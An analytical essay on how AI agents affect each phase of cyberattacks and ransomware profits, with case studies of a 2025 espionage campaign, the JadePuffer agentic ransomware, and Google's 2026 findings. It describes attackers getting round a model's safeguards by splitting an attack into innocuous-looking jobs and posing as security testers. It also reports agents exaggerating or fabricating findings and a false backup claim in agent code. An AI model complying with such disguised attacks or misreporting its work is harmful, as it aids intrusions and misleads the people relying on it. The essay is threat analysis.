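A group that is bad at encrypting files and disabling backups can instead steal data and threaten to publish it. The insurer Resilience found that 65% of the extortion claims it handled in the second half of 2025 involved no encryption, up from 49% in the first half, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Extortion-Only Attacks Increase, With Data Theft Dominating Ransomware Claims*. Some of these groups may have tried to encrypt files and failed, rather than choosing to skip encryption.

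Skipping a phase helps attackers only if the simpler crime is still profitable. In the SaferAI model of ransomware against a small company, Murray and colleagues assign an 80% chance of success to the phase in which attackers encrypt data and disable recovery. Skipping it would raise the technical success rate from 6.4% to 8%. If ransoms stayed the same size, the group would earn more only if more than 24% of victims still paid, compared with 30% when it also encrypts.

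Stealing data without encrypting it no longer seems to pay reliably. SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Groups May Pivot Back to Encryption as Data Theft Tactics Falter* explains that several groups copied the tactic from the Cl0p gang's very successful campaigns. But Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) reports that reaching hundreds of victims through one software flaw no longer guarantees hundreds of chances to get paid. Coveware, which helps companies respond to ransomware, expects groups to return to encryption because it puts more pressure on victims. Victims also have good reason not to pay after a data theft, since 30–40% of Resilience's customers who paid to keep stolen data from being leaked, sold or shared didn't get what they paid for.

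Many groups both steal the data and encrypt it. CyberScoop reported that Google saw data theft in 77% of the ransomware intrusions it observed in 2025, up from 57% in 2024. Stealing the data makes the attack longer, but it gives the group a second threat if the victim can restore its files.

### The phases that every route shares

Even with these substitutions, attackers still need someone to pay. In the two-path example, perfect access would raise the success rate only to 20%, because both paths go through the same later phases. Herley stresses that turning access into money is much harder than it looks.

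Recent figures on ransomware support this. Darkweb IQ estimates that access became about 70% cheaper between early 2023 and early 2026, and ransomware groups claimed 50% more attacks in 2025 than in 2024. Yet the ransoms that Chainalysis traced fell by 8% in 2025, and only 28% of victims paid, possibly the lowest share on record. If access had been the main thing holding these groups back, their income should have grown. Chainalysis expects to identify more payments, which could bring the 2025 total to about $900 million, but even then income per claimed attack would have fallen by about a third.

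This is fairly good evidence that the end of the attack chain limits ransomware, though other factors complicate it. Police disrupted several groups in the same period, and some groups pad their victim lists with old victims. The figures also reflect easy access from every source, including stolen passwords, so they don't isolate the effect of AI.

Spies and saboteurs don't need their victims to pay them. Herley notes that an attacker without a financial motive has often succeeded as soon as he gains access, although a spy may still have to stay hidden.

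### When substitutes run short

Attackers who buy access face risks that they would avoid by breaking in themselves. Brokers' adverts often appear days or weeks before anyone buys, and many include the victim's location, revenue or name. ZeroFox estimates that a company that discovers the intruder in that period has a roughly even chance of preventing the ransomware attack. Police also closed several major forums in 2025. Supply can also depend on a few sellers. On one forum that Rapid7 studied, two accounts had posted 79% of the offers.

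Darkweb IQ calls much of the cheapest access "operationally constrained", meaning that buyers can do little with it, so the example's 90% success rate is probably too high for a $439 purchase.

The price of access would also rise if many more groups wanted to buy it. With an 18% chance of a $60,000 ransom, a purchase brings in $10,800 on average. If AI doubled the success rate of the later phases, that average would rise to $21,600, and groups could bid much more for access. Brokers would then earn more from each new exploit, so progress in the later phases could make exploitation valuable again, even if it adds little today.

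Some attackers want a particular target, so they can't simply pick one that brokers sell access to. Suppose a group has a fixed list of targets, and brokers sell access to only one in twenty of them. With the odds from the two-path example, the group succeeds 2.8% of the time on average. If AI raises the success rate of the group's own exploitation to 50%, the average rises to 10.4%. Better exploits make this group almost four times as likely to succeed, though they did nothing for the group that could always buy access.

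Such attackers also reach far fewer victims. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley argues that they must make up for this by choosing targets worth more than average, which they can do only if the value is easy to see and concentrated in a few places. A defence contractor's weapon designs fit that description much better than a furniture wholesaler's customer records.

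### Trying hundreds of targets

Volume can also make up for a weak phase if any victim will do. With a 1% chance of success per target, the chance of at least one success across 300 independent targets is

1 − (1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ = 95%

Repeated attacks on a single target have usually been much less effective. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, points out that worms and networks of hijacked computers make huge numbers of nearly identical attacks, so a target's defences typically stop all of them or none. Creative AI agents might make each attempt different. To see what would happen then, Lohn models a target with n defences, each of which fails with probability p. The chance that at least one of N independent attempts gets through them all is

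L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

With ten defences that each fail 43% of the time, about one attempt in 4,600 gets through. Each added defence multiplies the number of attempts the attacker needs by 2.3, so about eight more would cancel a thousandfold increase in attacks. Lohn concludes that defenders can offset very large growth in attacks with fairly small additions to their defences.

Eight more independent defences is a lot for a real company, and Lohn acknowledges that defences can slow down or annoy employees. A new defence is also worth much less if attackers can go around it. For example, a filter on the company's website doesn't stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password. Lohn's p includes the chance that a defence is irrelevant to a particular attack, so p is higher when attackers have more routes.

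An attacker that remembers how it beat each defence needs far fewer attempts to get through. Suppose there are ten defences and each fails 5% of the time. An attacker that starts over after every failure needs about ten trillion attempts on average, while one that never has to beat the same defence twice needs only about 190. The defenders have to catch the attacker during those attempts. In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers each face 15 defences, each defence takes about 20 attempts to break, and the defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each attempt. The chance that any attacker gets through is less than 5%. If the defenders notice only 1% of attempts, each attacker has about a 6% chance of getting through, so with 100,000 attackers a breach is practically certain.

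Lohn also assumes that once defenders notice an attacker, they remove it and repair every defence it has broken. Defenders often failed to do this on the simulated company network in the Alias Robotics tests.

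## What do real campaigns show?

In real attacks, AI agents have done much of the work of breaking into networks, moving through them and sorting stolen data. People have usually picked the targets, set up the software that runs the agent, and decided what to do with the results. Spies seem to have achieved their final aim this way at least a few times. Criminals have also done damage with agents, but in the best-documented extortion case, the agent's mistakes may have made it impossible for the attackers to earn anything.

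### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that somebody was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

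The attackers built software that divided each attack into small jobs and passed them to Claude. Each job looked like ordinary technical work, and the attackers told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Once a person had entered a target, Claude mapped its systems, found a flaw and wrote an exploit. A person then approved the break-in. Claude collected passwords, worked out which systems they opened, moved between those systems and sorted the data it found by intelligence value. People also approved the use of stolen passwords and chose which data to take. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) report that a person also directed the final download.

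Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people supplied 10–20% of the total effort. By Amdahl's law, an 80–90% cut in human labour would let the same group run five to ten times as many attacks, but the actual saving was probably smaller. Anthropic based its estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of the activity, and an agent that carries out several operations a second may do a lot that people would not have bothered to do.

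The operator spent little time approving the agent's work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes on approval. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. At those rates, one person could approve both jobs for at least 16 targets in an eight-hour day, so the approvals were probably not the bottleneck.

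Checking the results may have taken longer. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work, and some discoveries it presented as important were already public. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Such errors can weaken any phase, because an agent that wrongly identifies a password as working will rely on it in the next phase.

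Mittelsteadt and colleagues think this problem is fading fast. They cite curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose developers received a flood of invented bug reports in 2025. By April 2026, they were receiving more reports of real flaws than before AI. But hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work still appeared online after PHP's developers fixed two flaws in the programming language in October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*. People who publish an exploit to get attention may not test it first, so this is weak evidence about what a careful attacker's agent would do.

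A handful of successes out of 30 might be a success rate of around 15%, but that isn't a good measure of the agent's ability. Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it found them, so it may have ended some attempts that would have succeeded. It's also unclear how well the targets were defended.

Some of the intrusions apparently achieved their intelligence goals, and the group then seems to have handed its access to other teams for longer operations. If so, it relied on an agent for the fast part of the attack and left those teams the part where an intruder has to stay hidden for months.

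### What attackers ask Claude for

Guru and colleagues also studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched the account holders' requests to the tactics and techniques in ATT&CK. About 69% of the account holders had used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, and 84% had used it for some form of evasion. Only 54 account holders, or 6.5%, had used it for lateral movement.

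An attacker who never gets into a network has no use for help moving through it, so the 6.5% figure doesn't show that AI is bad at lateral movement. If only a tenth of these people had ever got into a company's network, 6.5% of the whole group would be about two thirds of those who could have used the help. Much of the help with evasion consisted of disguising malicious code before an attack, which is a different skill from avoiding detection during one. This makes the figure for evasion less surprising, even though agents have done poorly at evasion in tests.

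Over the year, attackers began to use Claude somewhat more in the later phases. Requests for help with building tools fell by 12% between the first and second halves of the period, while requests for help with finding user accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9%. These changes are small, and Guru and colleagues selected the accounts in their sample partly for having enough detail to classify.

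They found that the number of techniques an attacker used was a poor guide to risk. The espionage group used 30, and dozens of attackers whom Anthropic rated as medium risk each used about as many. The group stood out because its software let Claude carry the results of one phase into the next, which the agents in the AgentCyberRange tests had trouble doing.

### JadePuffer loses the key

In July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig described what it considered the first ransomware operation that an AI agent ran from start to finish. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) uses that name for the attacker and reconstructs the attack from code that Sysdig captured.

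The agent got into an internet-facing server through a known flaw in a program for building AI applications. It searched the server for passwords and keys, looked for other systems it could reach, and found a storage service that still had its default password. It set up a way to get back in, then attacked its main target, a separate database server whose administrator account was open to the internet.

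The agent already had the administrator's password. Sysdig didn't see the agent steal it and doesn't know where it came from. A person may have supplied it, in which case the agent did not gain initial access to the main target by itself.

On the database server, the agent took over a configuration service by exploiting weaknesses that had been public for about five years. When an administrator account it had created didn't work, it fixed the problem 31 seconds after the failed login. It encrypted all 1,342 of the service's configuration records, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and then deleted entire databases.

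The agent made a serious mistake with the encryption key. It generated the key at random and displayed it once, but never saved it or sent it anywhere. Unless the attacker's software logged that output, nobody could have restored the records, even if the victim had paid.

The payment address appears as an example throughout the documentation for Bitcoin developers, so the agent may have reproduced it from its training data. But it is a real wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, and the attacker may control it. Clark could not tell which explanation was right. The agent's code also contained a comment that the data had been backed up before the deletion, but Clark found no evidence of a backup.

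This is a nearly perfect example of the weakest-link argument. The agent got through every technical phase, but if the address belonged to a stranger, the attacker would have earned nothing no matter how many companies they attacked, because the same mistake would have ruined every attempt.

*JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that the attacker returned to the same server later in July with the same contact address and a ready-made ransomware program. The program protects its encryption key so that the attacker can recover it, and its ransom note tells victims to email for payment instructions instead of giving a Bitcoin address. The attacker therefore fixed both faults within weeks, without needing a better model. It is unclear whether a person or an AI wrote the program.

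An agent still put the program in place. When a download failed, it spent less than five and a half minutes writing and revising scripts to get around the problem. Sysdig saw no data theft, leak site or payment portal, so the attacker's only leverage was the encryption. Somebody still had to answer the victims' emails and agree on a price.

JadePuffer's targets were poorly defended. The first server was probably a decoy, since Clark says it contained planted text and recorded the files the agent saved. The database server had an exposed administrator account and an unchanged default security key. In TechTarget's *First fully agentic ransomware attack sparks readiness concerns*, the security consultant John Bambenek stresses that the attack began with a well-known flaw. The case shows that an agent can link the phases of an attack when each is easy, but it's little evidence about whether an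 agent could do so against a company with good security.

### Google's cases from 2026

Google has found that attackers use AI mostly in the early phases of an attack. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first zero-day exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google found it first and may have prevented the attack. So an attack can fail even when the attacker has an exploit for an unknown flaw, if defenders discover the exploit early enough.

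In November, Google reported on a system called exploit_agent, which it had found on a server the operator had left exposed. The system compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security fix, identifies the flaw, writes an exploit and launches it. Help Net Security reports that Google had not previously seen attackers automate this work without a person involved. Because a fix reveals the flaw to attackers, companies that install fixes slowly are the ones at risk.

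The server also held data stolen from victims, along with scripts for the later phases. According to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, the scripts mapped internal networks, guessed passwords, installed back doors and removed those of rival attackers. Their use is only weak evidence that AI is good at exploitation and little else, because the operator may have had no reason to use AI where ordinary scripts would do. If the scripts were good enough, the later phases weren't bottlenecks, and better exploitation could have led to many more successful attacks. The operator seems to have been interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, but it is unclear what they did with the data. A comment on the server described the system as a pilot.

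Another campaign, in August 2026, exploited two flaws in the print-management software PaperCut. It began four days after the flaws became public and hit hundreds of organisations. TechRadar reports that the attacker probably used AI to build and test the exploits and to compile a list of targets. After gaining a foothold in a network, the attacker took control of its administrator accounts within minutes. It isn't clear whether an agent or a prepared script did this, or how many of the intrusions led to theft or extortion.

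Attackers can also download complete attack frameworks, which security testers built to check their clients' defences. Google confirmed that attackers had used two of them, CAIRN and PentAGI, against real targets. From August to early October, one attacker used a customised version of PentAGI to look for weaknesses at many organisations in Asia. Google expects espionage groups that depend on stealth to use these tools selectively, partly because the tools attract attention and sometimes invent details.

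### Ordinary weaknesses, more often

The NCSC reported on November 24 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) names Artex as the framework getting the most attention. Artex was reportedly also behind a break-in at the European Commission in October.

According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and their agents used tools already available to a typical attacker. The frameworks added speed, thoroughness and persistence at a low price. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems among the usual targets. The NCSC thought good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

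That is reassuring for well-run organisations, but it is also evidence against the weakest-link argument as a forecast of how many attacks will succeed. At a company with default passwords and nobody watching the logs, no technical phase may be hard enough to stop an agent. AI helped the attackers in these cases by letting them check far more organisations for such weaknesses, even though they got no better at any difficult phase.

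*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attacker a foothold that an agent or a person could use later. The NCSC gave no figure for the rise. The security company Infrawatch has counted 10,848 services on 8,105 machines running such frameworks, but legitimate testers use them too, so this isn't a count of attackers.

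### The cases side by side

| Case | Initial access | Moving through the network | Taking or destroying data | Final aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | AI, after a person approved | AI, after a person approved | AI sorted it, a person chose what to take | Apparently reached in a few cases |
| JadePuffer's first attack | AI, through a known flaw | AI, with a password of unknown origin | AI encrypted and deleted it | Payment doubtful |
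| exploit_agent | AI | Prepared scripts | Some theft, AI's role unclear | Unclear |
| PaperCut intrusions | Probably AI-built exploits | Very fast, AI's role unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| UK attacks since September 2026 | AI, through ordinary weaknesses | AI or people | Unclear | Downtime in some cases |

AI's role is clearest in the early phases, on the left of the table, and gets harder to see in the later ones. This could be because agents are still worse at the later phases, but in the two cases with the most detailed evidence, AI also did most of the work in the middle of the attack, which fits the results from cyber ranges.

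People's roles also differ from what the weakest-link argument would suggest. In the espionage campaign, they mostly chose targets and approved decisions, and nothing indicates that Claude couldn't continue without them. An intelligence agency may want a person to decide whether to break into a foreign ministry even if the agent can carry out the break-in.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents weren't trying to make money, so the incident is evidence that agents can breach a real company but not that they can profit from doing so.

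### Which attacks come to light

Each investigator sees only some kinds of attack. Anthropic can see what people do with Claude but not with other companies' models. Mittelsteadt and colleagues mention a breach of Mexican government bodies and water utilities, discovered in February 2026, in which the attacker used both Claude and OpenAI's models. Google found exploit_agent because its operator had left a server exposed, so a more careful operator would not appear in the record.

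Decoys have a different limitation. They record break-ins well, but they can't show whether a real victim would pay a ransom. Infosecurity Magazine reported that in the summer of 2026, researchers at the security company Symantec used a decoy to capture the instructions of an agent designed to run an entire attack without human approval. The agent had about 74 tools and could take up to 100,000 actions. However, the decoy didn't run the attacker's tools, so the capture shows what the agent was meant to do but not whether it could do it.

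Public reports leave out most failed attempts, which makes agents look more reliable than they are, but they also miss attacks that succeed without being detected. Investigators may also fail to recognise AI's part in an attack. Sysdig attributed JadePuffer to an agent partly because its code was full of comments explaining each action, and an agent that left no such comments could be mistaken for a skilled person.

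Finally, most of the evidence comes from companies that benefit from publicity about it. Sysdig and Google sell security products. Anthropic sells the model that the spies used, and argued in its report that defenders need such models too. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* noted that some security critics were sceptical of the company's account. These commercial interests are a good reason to doubt labels such as "first" and estimates such as 80–90%, but a weaker reason to doubt that the attacks happened. Sysdig also published enough of JadePuffer's code for other experts to check its main conclusions.

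### Did losses rise with the attacks?

If getting paid is still the hard part, intrusions should grow faster than criminals' income. This seems to have happened in 2025, when ransomware groups claimed many more attacks without earning noticeably more.

For 2026, there is more evidence about the first phases of attacks than the last. Google counted at least 8 zero-day exploits a month in 2025, compared with 11 a month in 2026 and 22 in August alone. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, Verizon's annual study of breaches found that 31% began with the exploitation of a flaw, up from 20% the year before. Exploitation overtook stolen passwords as the most common way in. One would expect this shift if AI had made exploits easier to develop, but because the figures are shares of breaches, attackers may have switched from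 passwords to exploits without breaking into more companies overall.

British figures seem to show serious incidents falling. The NCSC gave support in 337 cases in the year to August 2026, 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week* reported that the NCSC had handled 429 incidents the year before, 204 of them nationally significant.

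A 61% drop in nationally significant incidents is hard to reconcile with what the NCSC said in the middle of that year. In April 2026 its chief executive, Richard Horne, put the rate at about four a week and described it as fairly steady, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). At that rate, the total from September to April would already have been about 130. The NCSC may have changed how it classifies incidents, so the two years can't be compared safely. The annual figures also stop at the end of August, just before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC described in November.

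There is even less information on losses. There doesn't yet seem to be a published total for ransom payments in 2026. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* reported that the NCSC puts the cost of malicious cyber activity to British organisations at almost $20 billion a year, but a single figure can't show whether the cost is rising. A few very large attacks can also change the total more than thousands of small ones. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover alone had more than $260 million in direct losses after an attack in 2025.

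Criminals can also make money without persuading a victim to pay. Symantec's captured agent was supposed to install software that mines cryptocurrency on other people's machines. Other criminals steal access to AI models, then use it or resell it. Google's incident responders saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and up to $1 million in the worst cases. Resellers offered stolen access for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens. The NCSC lists illegal resellers as one reason agent-run attacks are now so cheap, so access stolen in one attack can make the next one cheaper.

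An attack can also harm its victim even if the attacker makes no money. If JadePuffer's payment address was a mistake, the attacker earned nothing, but the victim still lost its databases. Clark estimates that rebuilding one of the AI models targeted by the later ransomware would cost $75,000 to $500,000, whether or not the attacker collected a ransom. Criminals who struggle to get paid may eventually give up, but until then their difficulty does little to protect the companies they attack.
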